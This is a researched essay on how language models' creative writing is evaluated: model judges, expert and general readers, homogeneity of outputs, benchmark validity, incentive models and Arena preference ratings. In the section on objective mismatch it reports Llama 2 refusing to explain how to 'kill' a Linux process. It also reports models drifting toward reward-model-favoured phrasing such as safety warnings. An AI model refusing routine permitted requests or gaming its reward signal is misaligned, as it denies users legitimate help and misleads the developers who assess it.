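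Beluga-13B's correlation rose to 0.70 when they averaged the ratings of each system's stories and compared the rankings of the systems. An individual human rater's was 0.73, which is slightly inflated because each rater's own scores were part of the average. Over the hundred or so stories by each system, the judge's errors mostly cancelled out, as a metric's can with summaries. So a model judge could be good enough for a developer who wants to know which of two systems writes better stories, but not for a user who wants to pick the best of five drafts.

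That exception may not hold for current models, because the systems in 2024 were easy to tell apart. On Beluga's scale of 1 to 5, an older system called HINT averaged 1.49, GPT-2 averaged 2.63 and the human writers averaged 3.42. Five newer models that Chhun and colleagues added all scored between 3.84 and 4.08, and systems that close together are much harder to rank than systems a whole point apart.

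They also had no human ratings for the new models' stories, so they used the judges' scores instead and concluded that the models wrote at least as well as people. The 2026 result is a reason to doubt this, because a judge there scored model-written stories higher, while readers rated them only slightly higher.

The language models judged stories very consistently. When Beluga-13B rated the same story three times, agreement between its ratings was 0.80 to 0.93 on every criterion, well above the agreement among people. Detailed guidelines made the ratings match human ones less closely. Chhun and colleagues had people check 100 of Beluga's explanations, and found that 31% made claims without citing anything in the story.

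### Expert and general readers

Averages also hide differences between kinds of reader. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI-generated texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. In others, literary experts preferred professional writers' work to that of models. Those studies used different texts as well as different readers, so either difference could explain the conflict.

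For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, working from twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, then chose between human and model excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

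For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained GPT-4o further on the author's complete books and repeated the comparison.

| Judging writing quality | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's excerpt, ordinary models | about 27% | about 57% |
| Chose the model's excerpt, model trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement with each other, ordinary models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
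| Agreement with each other, trained model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The top row is converted from the odds ratios Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for general readers. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A developer would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two groups' judgments of the ordinary models. Extra training then reversed the experts' preference, which suggests they had disliked particular features of the models' prose, such as clichés, and hadn't simply favored human writing. The training removed many of those features.

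It is harder to design a score around general readers' preferences. As a group they clearly tended to prefer the models' stories, but any two of them agreed on a given pair barely more often than chance. A program could therefore match general readers' choices as often as they match each other's and still be almost useless for predicting which story the next reader will like. Matching the experts is a more demanding standard, but the experts' agreement with each other doesn't prove them right, because they had similar training and all lived in the United States.

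Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons that the same 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often called an excerpt easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. By majority vote, the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the AI excerpts came from ordinary models, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of cases after the models had extra training. These figures don't independently confirm the first paper's, because the writers were the same. When the writers later learned that they had chosen AI-written excerpts, some began to doubt their criteria.

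Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, predicted the experts' choices for a while. It identified 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts, and the higher its score for an excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it. But the tool was detecting authorship rather than quality. It flagged only 3% of the excerpts from the model trained on the authors' books, and its score no longer predicted what experts would reject. A developer who had used it in place of expert readers would have had no warning that it had stopped working.

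These experiments used models from 2024, and they test prose more than storytelling because the instructions already specified what should happen. When writers also have to invent the story, whether people or models do better can depend on the criterion. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 57 papers, describes a comparison in which people surpassed models in originality and humour, while the best models wrote more readable prose and followed the conventions of epic fiction more closely.

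### A good story told to everyone

Scoring stories one at a time, however accurately, misses variety, which is part of what makes a model good at storytelling. Suppose one model answers every request for a bedtime story with the same tale, which every parent rates 8 out of 10. Another writes a different tale each time, and these average 7. A test that scores single stories ranks the repetitive model higher, and a parent who asks only once is better off with it. But it is worse for a parent who asks again the next night, for a nursery where thirty children have all heard the tale at home, and for a magazine that receives it from 500 contributors.

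This happens with any score that averages over separate stories. Replacing every story in a set with the highest-scoring one never lowers the average. A scorer can detect the loss of variety only by comparing the stories with each other.

Current models repeat themselves. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models and five prompts. Eleven words turned up in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. They include the names Elias, Mara and Elara and words for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians, and are uncommon in published fiction.

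Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers were across a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

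Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Very similar answers were therefore two to three times as common as in the new comparison, a much smaller excess than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.11 baseline as only a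 guide to the scale.

The best-known example still shows little diversity, but with one dominant idea instead of two. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each answer from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%, with many rarer ideas making up the rest. In a newer group of 15 models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has shown that a group of human writers would do it less often.

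In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from the WritingPrompts forum. Using human judgements and three automatic methods, they found that the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic average narrative. This narrative resembled individual human stories well enough, but a collection of such narratives varied less than a collection by people. A test of single stories can't detect this difference.

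Simple remedies help only a little. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither telling a model what to avoid nor randomizing its word choice more did much to reduce the sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Some of the narrowing may come from training done after pretraining, as *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues for fiction.

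### The qualities a program can score

A defender of automatic scoring can reply that much of a story's quality is easier to pin down than originality. The best-supported example is how elaborate the story is. The judge in the 2026 study came closest to agreeing with readers on this criterion, and Chhun and colleagues' human raters agreed most on complexity, which the paper defines in nearly the same way. But elaborateness is easy to fake, because a model can add detail without improving the story.

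Newer evidence covers coherence, realism and completeness of plot. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) gave models the first and last sentences of a story and asked them to write what came between. Their judge consists of three copies of GPT-4o that examine the task, the story and the criterion, share notes and reach a yes-or-no verdict. On 50 stories, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. The individual annotators agreed with that majority 75%, 75% and 87% of the time, even though each of their votes counted toward it.

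By the standard of premise 2, that is a success on these three criteria, though a modest one. With 50 stories, the judge's figure could be off by about ten points. In the main test, the judge also passed GPT-4o's stories only about a third of the time, so if the 50 were similar, always answering "no" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The underlying model matters a lot too. On a set of practical problems, the same method reached 85% with GPT-4o but only 55% with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

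Some kinds of sameness are also easy to score, since a program can count how often stories place a character named Elias in a lighthouse. But a model trained to avoid those 11 words might tell the same story with a different name and setting, such as Tobias in a windmill.

Tan and colleagues propose a more general measure of variety, called semantic entropy. At each step of a story, the model writes ten possible continuations, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If P(c) is the probability of group c, then:

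semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The result ranges from 0, if all ten continuations mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.30), if they form ten equally likely groups. On practical problems, such as finding unusual uses for household objects, this measure agreed with people's judgements of variety better than four simpler metrics did. The researchers did not report a similar check for stories.

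On stories, GPT-4o scored 2.17 and the two versions of Qwen3 both scored 2.19. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4o's score corresponds to nearly nine different continuations out of ten, close to the maximum variety this measure allows. This seems to conflict with the studies that found models telling much the same story, but the measure may capture something different. It compares possible next steps within one story by one model, and two continuations can count as different because of a small detail, so a model could score 2.17 at every step and still put a clockmaker in most of its stories.

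## Why research favours what it can score, and what that does to models

A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes a model write better stories has to find readers, pay them and wait for their ratings. The researcher can test the same method on algebra by running a program, and get the result the same afternoon. According to premise 3, this difference leads researchers to favour tasks they can score, and according to premise 4, developers then put their effort into those tasks. Researchers have good reasons to like simple scores, though people usually make both points as complaints.

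### The case for simple scores

The most obvious reason research favours what it can score is cost. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks that included picking random numbers and writing poems. For the numbers, they collected 1,500 answers from each of ten models and counted all 15,000 with a program. For the poems, they paid people about $15 an hour to make 720 comparisons, which covered only 60 poems, on four of the ten topics and from three of the five large models.

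Automatic scores also let laboratories compare results, since anyone with the same questions and program can repeat the test. Developers can more easily skew preference comparisons in their own favour. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) points out that developers of chat models usually reported how often their model's answers beat a rival's on a set of prompts. They could easily choose prompts that suited their own model, and they often didn't publish the prompts.

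Scores also give some protection against wishful thinking, because a new model can do worse than the old one on, for example, a mathematics test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new ChatGPT model, presents it as a stronger writer and prints two poems about a retiring mailman as evidence, one by the old model and one by the new. The new poem may well be better, but OpenAI chose the request and the poems, and decided which poem was better.

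Small research groups depend most on automatic scores. For *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of small models at a university. Each took about three hours to train on one machine with eight processors and was tested on nine benchmarks. Hiring people to evaluate every model's answers would probably have cost more than the training. If only organisations with paid raters could make credible claims about models, outsiders could hardly check what companies say about their own products.

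Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, similarly attribute the popularity of mathematics tests to well-posed problems, unambiguous solutions, and answers that can often be checked by comparing two numbers. They add that most of what users ask for requires language skills and common sense that mathematics doesn't test. Their explanation is useful evidence for premise 3 because it concerns researchers' reasons as well as their choices.

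### What 445 benchmarks measure

Making a benchmark simple to score often lowers its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem across the field. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, they recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks used to measure it, the scoring method and the claims made about the results.

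| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Exact matching with an answer key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Exact matching only | 40.7% |
| A model judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Human ratings only | 1.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

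Reasoning and code generation, where tasks naturally have an answer key, made up only about a quarter of the benchmarks. A much larger share used exact matching, so researchers must also be using it to score many other abilities. One way to do so is to ask multiple-choice questions, which 40% of the benchmarks included. Bean and colleagues note that these questions are easy to score, but that models can exploit the format and it rarely resembles real use. They describe free text as more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate.

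Free text was also common, and 46.4% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. But at most 30% used human ratings or model judges, so at least 16% collected free text and used neither. Some of these probably tested code or worked mathematics, which a program can check.

Even with a good answer key, a benchmark score may support a narrower conclusion than researchers draw from it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of those they reviewed, have a problem even before scoring, because they often target qualities such as harmlessness that researchers define in different ways.

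These percentages are approximate, because two experts who independently reviewed 46 of the papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024, so model judges may well be more common now.

The review and Huan and colleagues' explanation make premise 3 convincing as a general tendency, with exceptions in both directions. The coverage audits found many tests of stories, which are hard to score, and none of reformatting data, which is easy to score.

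A high score can mislead even when the answer key is right. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability, partly because developers train towards the tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. He compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a benchmark's published physics questions but only 26% of its newly generated ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

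Fodor's other reason is that few benchmark makers show that high scores go with good performance on real tasks. He cites a study that interviewed 19 researchers, analysts and industry professionals, most of whom doubted this link. He also warns that a model might use a shortcut to solve a problem that a person would need insight to solve.

Much of his evidence comes from models such as BERT and GPT-4, and his doubts about models' mathematical ability are out of date. His point about real tasks holds up better, since even an excellent mathematics score doesn't show how a model would shorten a letter.

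### How effort shifts

Economists studied the problem behind premise 4 long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favour of what was tested.

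Suppose a team of developers has one unit of effort to divide between a scored task, such as mathematics, and an unscored one, such as letter writing. It puts m into the first and u into the second, so m + u = 1, and the value to users is √m + √u. We use square roots so that each extra bit of effort on a task helps less than the one before.

| Effort on the scored task | Score (√m) | Unscored quality (√u) | Total value |
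|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the team switches from an even split to only mathematics, its score rises by 41% while the value to users falls by 29%. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from moving the last tenth of the effort. A team can therefore favour the scored task quite heavily without doing much harm, as long as it doesn't abandon the other one. This conclusion depends on the square roots, which make the first bit of work on a neglected task especially valuable.

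Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how strongly the employer should reward the task it can measure. In simplified notation, the best rate of pay for measured performance is:

rate = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. R is larger when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The important number is k, the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and R is zero, a k of 0.5 gives a rate of 1. A k of 1 gives a rate of −1, so the employer would do better to offer no reward for measured work, or even to discourage it. If measured work makes the other task easier, k is negative. A k of −0.5 gives a rate of 5, so the employer should reward measured work more than if the two tasks were unrelated.

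The best-known remedy is weaker incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can easily check whether a builder finished a renovation on time, but not whether the builder was attentive or gave good advice. If the job is worthless without these qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This works only if the builder will do some good work without a bonus, so Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Another remedy is to divide the tasks into separate jobs, with strong incentives for the person whose work is easy to measure and weak ones for the other.

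Weaker incentives could help with the people who build models, many of whom presumably care how well a model writes even when nobody scores it. A company could stop judging its writing team by benchmarks. A research field can't do this so easily, because it has no single employer. Fodor points out that top scores bring conference papers, citations and media attention. A laboratory that cared less about scores would give up those rewards while its rivals kept collecting them.

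The remedy works less well when the worker is a model in training, because a model doesn't do extra work out of pride. The nearest equivalent to pride is the ability the model already has from its original training, which gentler later training might leave intact.

In 2022, the InstructGPT project tried something close to this to undo its models' losses on public tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". It strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which in effect weakens the incentive, but this lost much of the gain in reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores. At least for GPT-3, adding the neglected work back into training, by mixing in some of the original training text, worked better than weakening the reward.

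The researchers noticed the loss because the neglected tasks in that project had scores. If training on mathematics had hurt the model's letter writing just as much, the public tests wouldn't have shown it.

### Reward, training and evaluation

Developers can work hard on open-ended tasks and still train the wrong behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves training a reward model, training the language model against it and evaluating the result. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers wrongly assume success at one of these steps brings success at the others. They call this problem objective mismatch.

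The mismatch can arise between any two of the three steps. When developers train the language model, they usually take a rising reward as a sign of improvement, but the model may only have learned to use phrases that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model may also be a poor guide to what the evaluation is meant to measure. It typically predicts only 60% to 75% of the human choices held back for testing, and the people who made those choices aren't the eventual users. Finally, training can damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Lambert and Calandra think this last mismatch contributes least to the problem, but it is the easiest to observe, because developers can see whether the reward and the benchmark scores diverge during training.

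*The Alignment Ceiling*, a position paper, gives as one example Meta's Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. It also mentions ChatGPT's hedging, wordiness and repeated phrases. The paper argues that the reward model scored certain kinds of wording, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that training pushed the models towards that wording. This explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment to test it.

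The employer in the multitask model knows that it can't measure some of the work, but a developer who has a score for open-ended work may not realise how much the score misses. Lambert and Calandra therefore recommend testing reward models, for example by checking that their scores stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They also discuss retraining reward models on user feedback after a release. Some newer methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. This removes one of the links, but developers still have to choose whose preferences to collect and how to evaluate the result.

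### GPT-5.2 and the models that followed

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a trade-off much like the one in the multitask model. Users had complained that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had promoted in February 2025 partly for its help with writing. At an event for developers, Altman agreed that OpenAI had "just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

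This is good evidence that effort on one kind of task can leave a model worse at another, since a chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product. It is weaker evidence that the scores caused the shift. Altman said that OpenAI had chosen its priorities "for good reason", and customers pay for coding whether or not a benchmark measures it. OpenAI also heard users' complaints without needing a writing score.

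OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant five weeks later and said it had acted on users' feedback about tone, relevance and conversational flow. It acknowledged that problems with these qualities "don't always show up in benchmarks". The announcement gives percentages for factual accuracy, including 26.8% fewer invented facts on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model could search the web. For writing, it includes only the two poems about the mailman.

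*GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* describes many user reports that the model's writing and personality were much better than the previous version's, and that people could now use it for some writing and editing that earlier models had handled badly.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and again led with scores, mainly for coding, computer use and cybersecurity (Engadget, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*). But it also worked on style. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, gave slightly shorter answers in technical conversations, with less jargon and fewer odd turns of phrase (Help Net Security, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, 2026). OpenAI also trained GPT-6 to be better at everyday conversation before bringing it to ChatGPT (Engadget, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*).

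The neglect therefore looks like a temporary choice that OpenAI at least partly corrected, rather than a permanent shift towards tasks that can be scored. It is harder to tell whether the newer models write better than GPT-4.5, as Altman hoped, because the evidence consists of users' impressions and OpenAI's own descriptions.

### Base models and aligned models

West and Potts looked for abilities that models lose when developers train them to be helpful assistants. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text, with four versions that had received further training, including Meta's own. They call these four versions "aligned". Each version came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

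When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the aligned models strongly favoured 7. Meta's version chose it most of the time. When asked for a sequence of ten random numbers, the aligned models avoided repeating numbers, as people do, although a random sequence of that length usually contains several repeats.

The models also played rock paper scissors against a program that was given the probability of each of their moves and chose the best reply. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The larger base model lost 15 percentage points more often than it won, compared with 21 points for the best aligned model of that size and 50 points for Meta's version. In a hiding game, the larger base model won 75.5% of the rounds, and the best of the larger aligned models won 53.1%.

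For the poetry test, the base model and two aligned models, all of the larger size, wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Separate sets of comparisons determined the most original, most pleasant and most preferred of 15 poems on each topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred on only one and the most pleasant on none. People's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

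If the three models had been equally original, the base model would have had about a 1% chance of winning all four contests. The result is suggestive, but it covers one family of models and only 20 short poems from each model. Choosing a winner also favours a model whose poems vary a lot, since one striking poem is enough to win. Readers may also have counted some strangeness as originality. The base model's most original coffee poem, for example, begins with adenosine, a chemical involved in sleepiness.

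West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a popular public leaderboard tended to do worse on the random numbers and games. This supports the argument's conclusion that measured progress can diverge from other abilities. But a program can easily score those tests, so difficulty of scoring can't explain why the aligned models did badly on them. Developers probably never thought to train for unpredictability. The poems suggest a different problem, because training on people's preferences may have favoured pleasant writing over original writing. If so, the models lost originality because developers pursued a score for open-ended work, not because they neglected it.

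### When skills carry over

The loss in the multitask model shrinks quickly if work on the scored task also improves the unscored one. Suppose that a fifth of the effort on mathematics also counts towards letters, so the value is √m + √(u + 0.2m). A team that works only on mathematics reaches 1.45, while the best possible split reaches 1.50, so the loss falls from 29% to less than 4%. If two-fifths of the effort counts towards letters, working only on mathematics is the best choice.

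How much a model's gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks seems to depend on the training method. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other kinds of task. They then trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. When the model learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, its average score on four tests of conversation, instruction-following and similar skills fell from 45.7 to 21.1. When it learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers, the average rose to 53.2.

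Huan and colleagues measured accuracy on all four tests, so they showed that skills carry over from some scored tasks to others. Yin and colleagues, who included open-ended requests, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. A verifier rewarded correct final answers, while a reward model scored the whole response without seeing an answer key. The last two columns of the table show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's.

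| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this probably comes from the base model learning to answer prompts at all, which almost any training that rewards answers would teach. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with answer keys, didn't close the gap and reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

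Skills transferred even better from chat to verifiable tasks. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model had no access to correct answers. The chat-trained model scored only slightly lower than the one trained on verifiable tasks, with 11.7% against 14.3% on difficult competition problems and 56.4% against 61.1% on one of the two coding tests. A developer who trained this model only for its verifiable scores would therefore have missed much of the open-ended improvement and gained only a slight advantage in mathematics and code.

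This is nearly the opposite of what happened with InstructGPT. The two projects were four years apart and used different tests and models, so their results don't contradict each other. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise some signs of correct reasoning, which the reward models of 2022 may have done less well. Whatever the reason, the InstructGPT regressions are not evidence of a general conflict between pleasing users and doing well on benchmarks.

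Yin and colleagues tested small models and relied on model judges for the open-ended tests. They checked that longer answers and heavier formatting didn't explain chat training's advantage on Arena-Hard. But a judge and a reward model may share other biases, and the experiment didn't test storytelling or editing separately. It could also have missed a loss like the one West and Potts found, because a reward model that has learned people's preferences may favour the pleasant poem too.

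Because writing has no score, some researchers have tried to build one. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model to compare pieces of creative writing and uses its verdicts as a reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) aims to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, because models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. Premise 4 wouldn't lead us to expect researchers to take up a task that had no score, but both projects began by creating one.

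## Human preference ratings

Researchers can also score open-ended work by asking people to choose between outputs. A program can calculate a rating for each language model from enough of these choices, which lets developers compare a new model with an old one almost as easily as on a mathematics test. However, any mistakes readers make when choosing also affect the ratings.

### From votes to a rating

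The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, and the gap between two numbers determines how often one competitor should beat the other. In the units of the Elo system, which chess players use, the rule is:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A has an Elo rating of 1,500 and model B has 1,400, readers should prefer A's answer in about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. A 200-point lead raises that to about 76%, and a 400-point lead to about 91%. Reward models learn from people's rankings under the same rule but in different units, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. On both scales, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

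A program finds the ratings that best predict the votes. If A won 64 of its 100 comparisons with B, its rating will be about 100 points higher. If B also leads C by 100 points, the method predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no reader has compared the two. It can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. But readers might prefer A to B for its humour, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no three ratings can represent all of those preferences.

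### How Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it one of the most influential leaderboards in the field and noted that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Arena is now a company, and in 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million total votes and revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. It earns this money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories whose models it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.

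A user types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Votes don't count if the user already knew the models' names.

Arena also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of request, including creative writing. On 22 November 2026, the creative writing ranking drew on about 1.5 million votes and covered 425 models. The ratings below are from Arena (2026), and the values in the last column come from applying the Elo formula to them.

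| Model | Creative writing rating | How often the leader should beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,525 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,521 | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,490 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,446 | 61% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,266 | 82% |

The leader's four-point advantage is practically a tie. Even the tenth-placed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, should win 45% of its story comparisons with the leader, and it costs about a twentieth as much per task.

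The ranking also scored open-ended writing, and it showed the same decline that users had noticed in GPT-5.2. Sam Altman accepted their complaints about the model's writing in January 2026. GPT-4.5, which users said was easier to read, ranked 71st in creative writing, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting ranked 145th, although it was newer by most of a year. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

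Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several adjustments the site makes when it turns raw votes into ratings. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One removes votes on very common prompts, around 10% of the total, and the other removes votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, less than 4%. Arena later began discarding the votes of people with statistically odd voting patterns. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from chats that start with one model and that the site turns into a comparison partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so Arena estimates both effects and subtracts them.

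The number of votes differs a lot between models, and this can distort the ratings. Researchers compared several ranking methods on votes they had held back, and found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had an even number of comparisons, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results. In July 2025, Arena improved its scheme for giving less weight to pairings that appear often. Weighting can correct an imbalance, but it can't supply missing votes. On a small ranking from December 2025, the top model had only 179 votes, and LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) put its possible rank anywhere from 1st to 38th. (LMArena was the site's name at the time.)

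### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers someone preferred. That preference can differ from quality, satisfaction and benefit, although people often treat it as evidence of them.

Suppose a user asks two models to shorten a letter to an old friend, and both drafts are bad. The user may still prefer one, so a preference doesn't show that either draft has the quality a careful editor would look for. Satisfaction is whether the user is content with the result, and it can change after the vote, for example if the user rereads the letter the next morning and notices that the best anecdote is missing. The benefit is what the letter does, such as bringing the two friends back into contact, and it depends on the friend, who doesn't rate the drafts.

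In *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 presentation of the project, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Their site measures preference, which is easier to collect because it takes only a click. Preference probably matches satisfaction closely for a poem that someone reads once for pleasure. The two can differ greatly for advice about leaving a job, where the user chooses between two answers within a minute and finds out a year later whether the advice was any good.

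### Who does the rating

The person who made a request knows best what they wanted, but people often ask about things they don't know, so they can't easily tell whether an answer is correct. Hired labellers have time and written instructions, but they have to guess what somebody else wanted. Experts can check the content, but they cost more, and their taste may differ from that of the people who will read the output. Trained writers and general readers, for example, differed in taste when they judged fiction.

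Arena's voters write their own requests. Some want help with real work, but many are curious about the models and will never use the answer. For its video rankings, Arena once counted votes from people who happened to see someone else's prompt in a chat group, but since March 2026 only the prompt's author can vote.

Even labellers with the same instructions disagree. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors whose rankings trained the model agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time.

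An agreement rate of 73% can arise in very different ways. Every pair might have a better answer, which each labeller finds 84% of the time. Or 46% of the pairs might be so clear that everyone agrees, with labellers split evenly on the rest. A majority vote of several labellers would give nearly perfect labels in the first case, but in the second it would not resolve the 54% of pairs on which people are divided.

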